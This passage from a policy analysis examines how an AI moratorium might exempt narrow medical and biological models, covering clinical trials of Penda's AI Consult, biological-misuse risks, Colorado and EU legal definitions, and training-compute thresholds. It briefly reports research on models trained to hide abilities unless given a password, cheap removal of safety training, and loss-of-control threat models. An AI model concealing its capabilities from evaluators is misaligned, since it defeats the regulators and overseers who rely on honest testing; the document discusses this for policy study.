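It is also unclear whether Insilico's software would count as narrow. The program that found TNIK works only on drug targets, but Ren and colleagues say it uses several AI engines, including generative pretrained transformers, the type of model behind ChatGPT. The program also draws on scientific papers and grant applications. An exemption based on purpose would cover the program, but Yudkowsky's version might not, because it rules out models trained on internet text. Drug companies that mix molecular data with published research would need to know which parts of their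 systems an exemption covers.

### General models in clinics and laboratories

AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, is a medical product that runs on a general model. It checks clinicians' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with an explanation if something looks wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI staff, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of these clinicians' patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent of the other clinicians' patients, a difference that could be due to chance.

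The tool runs on GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, with no medical post-training. Penda's staff gave the model written instructions, a summary of clinical guidelines and some examples, and could replace it with another general model at any time. This makes AI Consult even harder to classify as narrow than a clinical assistant whose model has had medical training.

The same tool did less well in a randomised trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without AI Consult. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other group.

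WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the outcome as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the estimated reduction in the odds of failure, adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics (one had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other), but the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told the broadcaster that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

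In the trial, an expert panel reviewed 2,000 visits and was considerably more likely to judge the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had AI Consult. The panel also reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts and rated about 4 per cent of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The model cost about four US cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool is safe and that any benefit to patients is probably modest.

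Penda's earlier history suggests how much a simpler system might achieve. In 2019 and 2020 it added decision trees to its medical records to remind clinicians what to do for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that this, together with other improvements, raised adherence to guidelines from 40 per cent to over 90 per cent within a year. Penda turned to a general model because primary care patients bring a wider variety of complaints than the decision trees could cover.

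General language models have also begun to contribute to laboratory research. In October 2025, researchers at Google and Yale University described C2S-Scale, which they built by further training Google's open language model Gemma on data from individual cells. It predicted that an experimental cancer drug, silmitasertib, would make certain tumour cells easier for the immune system to recognise under particular conditions, and tests on human cells supported the prediction. Google's AI co-scientist, which is based on its general model Gemini, has proposed repurposing existing drugs to treat leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in the laboratory. Neither result is close to a treatment. But both came from models first trained on general text, so an exemption limited to models trained only on biological data would have excluded them.

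### How much of the benefit an exemption would protect

Nobody has measured what share of AI's medical benefit comes from narrow systems, but the trial evidence favours them. Among image-reading tasks, *Augmentation or erosion?* finds the strongest evidence for breast screening and colonoscopy, and the AI systems that read these images would probably qualify for a narrow exemption. The exemption would protect most of the medical benefit shown so far in randomised trials of this kind.

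However, trial results lag behind the technology. MASAI had recruited nearly all its participants before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and the Kenyan trial tested a model that OpenAI has since replaced with better ones. General models also help in ways that clinical trials don't measure. When a biologist uses a chatbot to write the code that analyses an experiment, the biologist gets the credit for any drug that results. The evidence therefore understates the contribution of general models by an unknown amount.

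The answer also depends on what happens to existing general models. If a pause stops only the training of new ones, Penda can keep using AI Consult and other clinics can copy it. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) says that "model performance is no longer the limiting factor" and credits careful design and staff training for much of the tool's success. OpenAI was promoting its own product, but the claim counts against the argument that medicine urgently needs more powerful general models. Clinics could spend years learning to use the ones they have. A ban on possessing those models, which Schlangen thinks the Sanders–Casar bill contains, would prevent that.

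ITIF argued against the Sanders–Casar bill on 3 September 2026. Its president, Daniel Castro, called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the most dire risks "speculative", and said that safety research should proceed alongside the development of more capable systems. But the tangible benefits come from systems that already exist, and the further benefits that a pause would prevent are predictions, as the risks are. Castro may be right that the benefits are more likely, but he cannot dismiss the risks only because they lie in the future.

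Castro also argued that China would keep developing advanced AI whatever the United States did, and that a ban would give China a strategic advantage. This is a serious objection to an American ban, but less clearly an argument about medicine, because Chinese companies that carried on would presumably discover many of the same drugs and sell them abroad. Patients would lose more under a treaty that both countries obeyed, which would also best address Castro's worry about China.

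Supporters of a pause reply that medicine can advance without general AI. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter, makes this argument in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to stop developers from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system, and thinks AI tools without that combination could deliver most of what people want, including medical advances. Supporters also argue that scientists can still find a cure after a delay, whereas nobody can reverse human extinction.

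That second argument offers little to people who would die during the delay. How many would die depends on what slows medical progress. For someone diagnosed with pulmonary fibrosis today, a better model next year would probably come too late, because any drug it discovered would still need years of trials. AlphaFold's record supports this view, since its many new structures have so far led to no visible increase in early drug work on the newly solved proteins. But if a future general model could shorten the trials themselves, or reliably predict which drugs would fail, a pause would lead to far more deaths than the present evidence suggests. A six-month halt would do little harm in either case. Over the decades that MIRI has in mind, the number of deaths becomes very uncertain, and an exemption for narrow systems would resolve only part of that uncertainty.

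### Misuse of biological models

A biological model can be narrow and still dangerous. Jonas Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguishes the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. Language models could help more people attempt to misuse biology, because they explain specialist knowledge to non-experts. Design tools matter more for experts, because they could increase the harm a skilled group can do. Exempting models that work only on biology would exempt the design tools from the moratorium.

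In 2025 RAND Europe, a policy research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools*. They identified more than 1,100 such tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced for capabilities that could contribute to misuse. They placed 13 in the category that most needed action. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and modify them.

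The index measures potential rather than demonstrated harm. A tool that predicts how a change affects a virus does not produce the virus, and an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. The same tool may help scientists design vaccines or follow a pathogen's evolution. Even so, the index is a reason not to exempt all biological AI as a class, because most of the tools it ranked as most worrying would qualify, and their developers would not need permission.

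Some developers have tried to reduce the danger by leaving material out of the training data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 with several partners in February 2025. The model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA and related genetic sequence from across the tree of life, which took more computation than MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. Evo 2 can predict which mutations cause disease, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and this may help doctors. The developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include people, animals and plants. As they intended, Evo 2 then performed poorly on human viruses in their tests.

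EvolutionaryScale, a company that makes protein models, took a similar precaution with the open version of its model ESM3, removing data on viruses and certain toxins. Excluding such data makes a model less useful to researchers who study viruses for legitimate reasons. It also protects less well once a developer publishes the model's parameters. James Black and colleagues found in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025) that further training could restore some of the abilities that Evo 2's developers had withheld.

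The timing of an exemption matters because a regulator who later withdraws it cannot recall copies of a biological model that the developer has already published. It would be safer for the regulator to set conditions before training begins, such as which data the developer must leave out, and to decide separately whether the developer may release the model openly or must give access only to approved laboratories. Controls outside the model would also help. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whatever software the customer used to design them.

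### Which danger the pause is meant to prevent

A government may pause AI because it fears that people will misuse it or that the systems will escape human control. These reasons lead to different exemptions. Someone worried about loss of control wants to stop systems that can plan, deceive people, write software and pursue aims over long periods. Evo 2, a biology model, produces and evaluates DNA sequences. It cannot use language to persuade anyone, and it cannot act by itself, so making it ten times better at genetics would not bring it much closer to taking over a computer network. Yudkowsky's possible exception for biology models fits this reasoning.

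The same exemption makes little sense for a pause meant to prevent biological attacks. The breadth of a model's abilities is almost no guide to whether it could help someone modify a pathogen, and a specialised model may do this better than any chatbot. Officials would need to examine the training data, the abilities relevant to misuse and the plans for release. They could still exempt many medical systems without much work, because a model that looks for tumours in medical images, for example, would not help someone make a weapon.

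The two dangers overlap somewhat, because a general AI system that had escaped human control could use openly available biological tools, much as a human attacker could. Under MIRI's draft, a careful director-general might refuse to exempt a dangerous biology model, but the carve-out clause does not require a biosecurity review, and the agency's specialists would mostly be AI experts. The Sanders–Casar bill covers both dangers more directly through its list of precursor characteristics.

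Penda's AI Consult raises the opposite problem, because its purpose is harmless but it depends on a general model. Officials worried about loss of control would ask whether exempting such products encourages companies to train stronger general models. Those worried about misuse would ask whether the clinic's version still answers dangerous biology questions. Transpara would pass either review quickly, and it has the strongest trial evidence of any system described here.

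## Defining narrow AI by purpose, ability or generality

Whichever danger a moratorium addresses, its drafters have to define the exempt systems in terms that a developer can apply before starting work and a regulator can check. Colorado and the European Union have already written definitions to separate the AI systems they regulate strictly from those they regulate lightly. They did not write them for a moratorium, but the results show how such definitions work once companies have a reason to want their systems classified one way or the other.

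### Intended purpose

Colorado's revised AI law covers software that influences decisions about people's jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. From 1 January 2027, companies must tell people when they use such software and explain decisions that go against them. The state replaced its 2024 law shortly after Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026).

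The final text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), exempts any "medical device subject to oversight by" the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from these duties. It also exempts drug and device makers' research and development that the FDA oversees, such as clinical trials.

The exemption depends on purpose because American law defines a medical device by its intended use. A product is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA infers that intent largely from labels, advertising and other claims. Suppose a company sells the same language model to hospitals as a tool for diagnosing pneumonia and to the public as a writing assistant. Only the hospital product is a medical device. If a moratorium borrowed Colorado's clause, the company could seek the exemption by arguing that it was training the next version for hospitals.

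Colorado's other definitions also depend on a system's stated or intended use. A chatbot falls outside the law if nobody markets, configures or intends it for important decisions about people and its terms of use forbid that use. A developer makes an "intentional and substantial modification" only by changing the system's stated or contracted use, so a company could put a far more capable model inside its recruitment software without making one. The law separately requires notice of updates that affect performance relevant to the intended use. This approach is reasonable for Colorado's aim, because an unfair refusal of a job or a loan comes from how an employer or bank uses the software. But a moratorium on general AI has to deal with abilities that the developer may never advertise.

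A purpose clause can also fail to cover systems that its drafters want to exempt. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some software that advises doctors from the definition of a medical device, provided that doctors can check the basis of each recommendation. A clinical assistant that explained its reasoning well might therefore not qualify for a device exemption that a more opaque product received. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) lists a separate exception for organisations covered by federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals, so this hardly matters in Colorado. A protein model in a university laboratory would also fall outside the device clause. Even a drug company might not qualify while choosing a drug target, years before the FDA has a trial to oversee.

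Industry groups help decide which purposes a law exempts. The Colorado BioScience Association's *2026 Colorado Legislative Session Wrap-Up* (2026) credits the trade group with getting the device exemption into the bill before its introduction. The 2024 law exempted systems that a federal agency such as the FDA had approved or cleared. The new clause also covers devices that the agency has authority over but has never reviewed individually. An exemption from a moratorium would be worth far more, and other industries would presumably ask for their own.

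European law also gives weight to what a company says its product is for. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Omnibus package. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a component has a safety function only if that is its intended purpose "as determined by the provider", the company that puts the system on the market.

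In May, the European Commission published *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which Enzai, an AI governance company, reads as letting a product's marketing override a contractual limit on its use. A regulator using this approach could act against a firm that sold its "medical" model for general office work, but the approach would not help against a firm that sold the model only to hospitals and used it internally for AI research.

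### The task a system performs

The AI Act contains another exemption, based on what a system does within a larger process. The Act lists uses that normally count as high-risk, such as screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk and meets at least one of four conditions, which the law firm Cuatrecasas sets out. The system must perform a "narrow procedural task", improve the result of work a person has already completed, detect patterns in decisions without replacing human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. Sorting incoming documents into categories is a typical narrow procedural task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

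The provider decides whether its own system qualifies, a mechanism that the law firm Addleshaw Goddard calls a filter. The provider must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, and national authorities can ask to see the document. The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement. *Modificación del RIA* (Fernández Hernández, 2025) reproduces the Commission's argument that registration was a disproportionate burden for systems that pose no significant risk.

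The EU's data protection bodies objected, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, and the final Omnibus kept registration. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the Omnibus simplified the information providers must enter. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the less detailed entries will make it hard to track these systems across countries.

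Nobody yet knows how honestly providers will classify their systems, because the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to late 2027 and mid-2028. A New York City law on hiring software gives some indication. Since July 2023 the city has required employers to publish bias audits of automated hiring tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgment, but employers decide for themselves whether a tool does so. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from 18. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because any of them might have decided that the law didn't apply.

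Misclassification would do more harm under a moratorium than under EU rules. An EU authority can reclassify a system and fine a provider that deliberately avoided the rules, and the provider can then make the system comply. Under a moratorium, a developer that wrongly exempts a training run may have a finished model before anyone reads its assessment.

The word "narrow" in Article 6(3) describes a task with little influence on a decision, whatever else the system can do, so it also has little to do with narrow AI. A general language model used only to file referral letters would meet the condition, but software that can only find tumours would not, because it is useful only when it changes a radiologist's decision. (Most software that reads scans comes under the Act's separate rules for medical devices, where the Article 6(3) exemption does not apply.) Colorado's law uses almost the same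 phrase for an even smaller class of functions, those that neither influence an important decision nor generate a prediction or inference about a consumer.

The EU can use "narrow" this way because a separate chapter of the Act regulates general-purpose models, whatever products companies build on them. A moratorium that borrowed Article 6(3) without such a chapter might exempt both the letter-filing system and the model inside it.

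One rule in the Commission's draft guidelines would be useful in a moratorium. According to Cuatrecasas, a system loses the exemption if it is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about a person. This includes AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. Gowling WLG's *Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* adds that companies cannot avoid the rule by dividing a system into modules. Under a similar rule in a moratorium, a laboratory could not exempt separate tools for reading papers, writing code and analysing results if it ran them together as an automated AI researcher.

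### Generality

The AI Act defines general-purpose models, as opposed to finished products, by ability. Such a model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many kinds of product. The definition excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before releasing them. A moratorium on development that copied this exclusion would exempt the work it aimed to stop.

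The Act doesn't specify how much generality is significant or how many tasks make a wide range. The European Commission considers a precise list of tasks unworkable, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model should normally count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because models use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It thinks no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities.

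The guidelines give examples of models that fall outside the definition even though their training took 10^24 FLOP. Models for playing chess or video games, or for simulating weather and physical systems, normally fail the output condition. A speech transcriber meets both conditions, since it produces text, but the Commission would still exclude it if transcription is all it can do competently. The Commission treats models that read text aloud, sharpen images or generate music the same way.

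The test is only a starting point. A developer can show that a model that meets it is narrow, and a model that fails it can still count as general-purpose if unusually capable. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, objects that "significant generality" remains undefined.

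The output condition works well for many scientific models. Evo 2 exceeds the compute threshold but falls outside the definition because it generates DNA sequences. C2S-Scale, which builds on a language model, generates text and would probably fall inside. The condition works less well when researchers want to combine text and scientific data in one model. A protein model that could explain in English why a mutation matters would be more useful to a doctor, but that feature might bring it under the definition.

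Code causes a similar problem because the Commission counts it as text. A large model that writes faster algorithms would initially be presumed general-purpose, while one that arranges components on a chip would not, even though both can cut the cost of training.

Even with full access to a model, a regulator would have to decide what counts as one task. Software that recognises 200 conditions on chest scans could be counted as doing one task or 200. The Commission's examples avoid this difficulty because each model has an obvious single use. A company that built a model for "scientific reasoning" might claim that this was a single use too.

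### Measuring generality before and after training

Before a training run, an inspector can examine the planned data, the kind of output and the size of the model. Sometimes this is enough to show that the model will be narrow. For example, a model that sees only amino acid sequences has no way to learn English. But a broad collection of text hardly limits what a model might learn. Developers can forecast some of the results. According to its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI used much smaller training runs to predict the model's average error on text and its success on some programming problems, but other abilities were hard to predict. A forecast of average error does not show which tasks a model will be able to do.

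Evaluators can test an existing model on many unrelated tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes a battery of such tests covering ten equally weighted areas of human cognition, including mathematics, memory, and reading and writing. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 a little under 60. A protein model would score close to zero, so the battery easily separates very narrow models from very general ones. It is less helpful for a model that is excellent at mathematics and code but poor at everything else. Such a model could score low overall and still be able to do AI research, so a regulator would need the score for each area as well as the average.

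When a model passes a test, evaluators know that it has the ability, but a failure is harder to interpret. The evaluators may have given poor instructions, or the developer may have trained the model to hide what it can do. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built models of this second kind for *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024). The models performed badly unless the user's request contained a password, but further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden abilities. A regulator checking that a model is narrow would therefore need permission to train it as well as to question it. Even then, the regulator would learn little about how the model performs on tasks that nobody thought to test.

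### Systems that someone could easily modify

The bill from Sanders and Casar covers AI systems that have the forbidden abilities and those that "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Without the second category, a developer could train a general model, instruct it to discuss only medicine and call it narrow.

Restrictions of this kind are cheap to remove. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a language model whose parameters Meta had published. Deleting knowledge from a model has not proved much more secure. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied existing methods for making models forget facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts. The models recovered 88 per cent of their original accuracy on the facts left out of the retraining.

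But the clause also makes a ban much wider. A regulator would have to judge a clinical assistant by the most general system that someone could easily make from it, and so would treat most products built on a large language model like the model itself. Outsiders can modify a model more easily if its parameters are public, and the methods keep improving, so a system that was lawful when a hospital bought it could become unlawful even if neither the hospital nor the developer changed it.

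Drafters could reduce this uncertainty by defining "easily", for example as what a skilled team could do within stated limits on money, time and data. The protein model would clearly stay exempt under such a rule, because teaching it to write English would mean training a new language model. The clinical assistant probably would not stay exempt, but its developer would know what to test before selling it.

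### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre combines generality with autonomy and intelligence. Autonomy is the ability to carry out multi-step tasks, or take complex actions in the world, without much human oversight. Generality is a wide scope of application, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but not general. AlphaFold is highly intelligent in this sense but neither autonomous nor general.

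Aguirre thinks that systems with all three properties could replace people and escape their control. His proposed rules become stricter with each property. Developers could train a system strong in one property without permission, though regulators could set conditions on its use. They would have to register a system strong in two before training it and provide evidence of its safety before release. For a system strong in all three, they would need approval in advance and much stronger evidence of safety. Aguirre would prohibit such systems above a set amount of compute until countries agreed to lift the limit.

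The combination helps explain why a language model that answers a doctor's questions may be less dangerous than the same model running a laboratory unattended. Its weakness is that developers can add autonomy quickly, often without retraining, by connecting a chatbot to software tools and a program that keeps prompting it for the next step. Aguirre allows for this by counting a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. This closes the loophole but brings back the uncertainty about what counts as "easily", and it may leave very few capable general models with only two of the properties.

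The scheme is less effective against misuse. A biological design tool that could help someone make a toxin might be strong only in intelligence, so its developer could train it without permission.

### The three test cases under each definition

The table applies each definition to the three test cases as if a moratorium had adopted its wording. The results are inferences, because no regulator or court has used the definitions this way.

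| Definition | Protein model | Clinical assistant | System that designs AI chips or algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose (Colorado's device clause) | Exempt only in company research that the FDA oversees | Exempt if it counts as a medical device | Not exempt |
| Task (Article 6(3)) | Doubtful, though its developer could call the work preparatory | Exempt for filing notes but not for suggesting diagnoses | Doubtful, for the same reason as the protein model |
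| Generality (EU definition and guidelines) | Exempt | Not exempt | Exempt if it only arranges components; presumed general if it is large and writes code |
| Combination (Aguirre) | No permission needed for training | Registration and safety evidence; advance approval if it could easily act alone | No permission needed for a simple layout tool; advance approval for an expert general agent |

The clinical assistant's classification varies the most because some definitions apply to the product and others to the model inside it. A moratorium could regulate the two separately by letting companies adapt and sell assistants built on models that existed when the pause began, and applying rules to any new underlying model based on the model's own generality.

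None of the four definitions deals properly with systems that design chips or algorithms. Colorado's clause excludes them because they aren't medical, and the EU guidelines may catch them because they write code, but neither reason relates to their effect on the cost of training. If drafters widened the tests of generality and combined properties enough to catch a simple layout tool, they would probably catch much ordinary engineering software too. They would do better to restrict chip and algorithm design by name, as MIRI's draft treaty does.

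## Setting the exemption by training compute

A moratorium can exempt every system whose training compute stays below a set limit. This is firmer than a definition based on purpose or generality, which a regulator has to interpret and often cannot apply until the model is finished. A developer can calculate a system's training compute before the training run begins, but nobody can reliably forecast everything a large model will be able to do.

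In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) make the case for using training compute to regulate general-purpose models. Companies already estimate the compute of a large run when they plan it, because the run costs millions of dollars. A cloud provider can confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. A developer might well adjust a model to score just under a limit on a particular test, but unless its training methods improve, it can't cut compute much without making the model less capable.

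The evidence linking training compute to risk comes mostly from language models. More compute lowers a model's average prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater ability, and greater ability can bring greater risk. Each of these relationships is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". They would use a threshold mainly as a first filter to select models for testing, then base further restrictions on the results. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, but the provider can present evidence that it does not.

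The second step is hard to copy in a moratorium, because the best evidence comes from testing the trained model, which the developer isn't yet allowed to train. An official would have to judge the application from the planned data and design, or allow training to begin under supervision.

### Calculating training compute

The approximation introduced earlier is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

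The parameters are those the model uses to process each token, and the token count includes repeats.

For the DNA model Evo 2, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, give 40.3 billion parameters and 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of genetic sequence:

6 × 40.3 × 10^9 × 9.3 × 10^12 ≈ 2.25 × 10^24 FLOP

Whether a model exceeds a compute limit can depend on whether repeated passes through its training data are counted. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, report that the protein model ESM3 has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion unique tokens using 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula 6 × parameters × tokens gives only 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP for that model size and token count. The reported total would correspond to about 1.8 trillion tokens, so the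 model probably went through its data more than twice. Counting only unique tokens would put ESM3 below MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, while the developers' figure puts it just above.

Using a model's total number of parameters can also give the wrong estimate. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so an inspector who put the larger number into the formula would overstate the training compute by a factor of 18. The number format also matters, because chips can do more operations per second at lower precision. MIRI's draft counts either the total operations or their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher.

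The formula doesn't work for AlphaFold, which applies the same parameters repeatedly to pairs of amino acids, so its training compute has to be estimated from the hardware. The 2021 paper on AlphaFold 2 describes about 11 days of training on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, or roughly 3 × 10^21 FLOP if the chips ran at 40 per cent of their rated speed. FMAI Hub's *Evo 2*, a web summary, says Evo 2 took about 150 times more compute than AlphaFold, which would put AlphaFold at 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The summary doesn't give the version of AlphaFold or the method of counting, so the hardware estimate is more reliable. RoseTTAFold, a similar program, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 FLOP and would have cost about $10,000 to train in 2023, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023).

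Most of the compute used to train a medical language model goes into the general model it is built on. Google built MedGemma, a family of open medical models, on its general model Gemma 3. According to Google's technical report, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was trained on 14 trillion tokens, so pretraining it took about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The table compares these models with several others that Brixi and colleagues list. The token count for ESM3 is the one inferred above.

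| Model | Field | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training FLOP | Highest limit passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoseTTAFold | Protein structure | Formula unsuitable | Formula unsuitable | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | None |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structure | Formula unsuitable | Formula unsuitable | About 3 × 10^21 | None |
| Evo 1 | DNA | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.3 × 10^22 | 10^22 |
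| OLMo 2 | General language | 13 billion | 5.6 trillion | 4.4 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| xTrimo | Proteins | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | 10^23 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 98 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Evo 2 | DNA | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Gemma 3, base of MedGemma | General language | 27 billion | 14 trillion | 2.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General language | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
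| Llama 3.1 | General language | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10^25 | 10^25 |

### Which models a cap would spare

Evo 2 and Gemma 3 took almost exactly the same amount of compute to train, although Evo 2 processes only genetic sequences and Gemma 3 can write essays and software. No compute cap could reliably allow Evo 2 and stop Gemma 3. A cap of 5 × 10^23 FLOP would stop the narrow models xTrimo, ESM3 and Evo 2 but allow OLMo 2, a general language model.

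A cap of 10^22 FLOP would exempt RoseTTAFold and probably AlphaFold 2, along with most software that analyzes medical images. A cap of 10^23 would also exempt Evo 1, and the smaller version of Evo 2, with 7 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, would be almost exactly at the limit. A cap of 10^24 would still block ESM3, which exceeds it by 7 per cent, and the full Evo 2, which exceeds it by more than half. Drafters who set the cap at 10^24 or lower would need a separate exemption if they want biologists to keep building models the size of ESM3 and Evo 2.

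A cap of 10^25 would allow every biological model in the table, so none would need an exemption. It would also allow Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art in 2025. A government worried about general models as capable as DeepSeek-V3 would gain little from this cap.

Few biological projects would need the exemption, but those that did might benefit from their size. Hayes and colleagues trained ESM3 in three sizes, and the largest was the best at designing proteins to difficult specifications. It scored 0.895 on a standard test of structure prediction, compared with 0.865 for the older ESMFold. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* argues that further abilities emerge with scale, though the company has a commercial interest in saying so. These are gains in laboratory tools, and it is hard to say how many treatments a cap would prevent.

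### Whether to count the general base

A company that makes a clinical assistant may do only a small part of the assistant's training. Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took around 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Apart from a small robotics model, the largest share they knew of was about 14 per cent. For an assistant built on Gemma 3, fine-tuning would take 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP at 1 per cent and 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP at 14 per cent.

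A moratorium with a cap of 10^24 would allow the assistant at either level if it counted only the company's own training. If it also counted the base model's training, it would stop the assistant even at 1 per cent, because Gemma 3 alone exceeds the cap. MIRI's draft does not count the compute used to train base models that existed before the treaty, and it limits further training to 10^23. It could therefore allow the lighter version, with approval, but would stop the heavier one unless its developer obtained a carve-out.

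Regulators and researchers disagree about which training compute to count. A recital to the EU's AI Act, a passage that explains the law's intent, includes pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining. They argue that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that remeasuring every fine-tuned version would heavily burden companies and bring many more of them under regulation. Their approach suits a reporting rule, where the original developer has already declared and tested the base model. In a moratorium, it would let a company take a base model below the cap and train it further without limit.

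Post-training also uses more compute than it used to. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The base model took 3.3 × 10^24, so this rounded figure suggests that the later training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Heim and Koessler cite research showing that better post-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest a safety margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements of this kind.

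A regulator could count only new training if the base model already existed when the moratorium began, and all training, including the base model's, if it was developed later. In both cases the regulator would have to add up successive runs. Otherwise a company could split 10^24 FLOP of further training into a dozen runs that each stayed below 10^23.

Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model can become more capable than its own training compute suggests. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, say that rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may need to cover such models whatever their compute. A hospital might have good reason to want a distilled model, since a small model can run on the hospital's own computers and keep patient records there. But if a rule counted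 only the compute used to train the small model, a company could turn a banned general model into an exempt medical one with many of the same abilities.

### Separate limits for biology

A drafter can also set different thresholds for different fields. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, did this in the United States. It required companies to give the government their plans, security measures and safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For a model trained "using primarily biological sequence data", the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

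The order didn't stop anyone from training a model, but its thresholds were the reverse of an exemption for narrow AI, because the one for biological models was lower than the general one. ESM3's training compute was about ten times the biological threshold and Evo 2's was more than 22 times, while neither came near the general threshold. The stricter rule made sense because the government was worried about biological weapons as well as general AI. A moratorium that used the same two thresholds as caps would block Evo 2 but allow Llama 3.1.

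A moratorium meant only to prevent superintelligence could reverse the order's approach and set a higher limit for biological models than for general ones, for example 10^25 FLOP and 10^24 FLOP respectively. This would let biologists train a model with about four times the compute of Evo 2, while still capping the exemption. The word "primarily" would then become dangerous, because a developer could make 51 per cent of the training data DNA and the rest ordinary text. In a run of 10^25 FLOP, the text would account for nearly 5 × 10^24, more than the entire training of DeepSeek-V3. A generous limit for biology would therefore need to apply only to models trained almost entirely on biological data.
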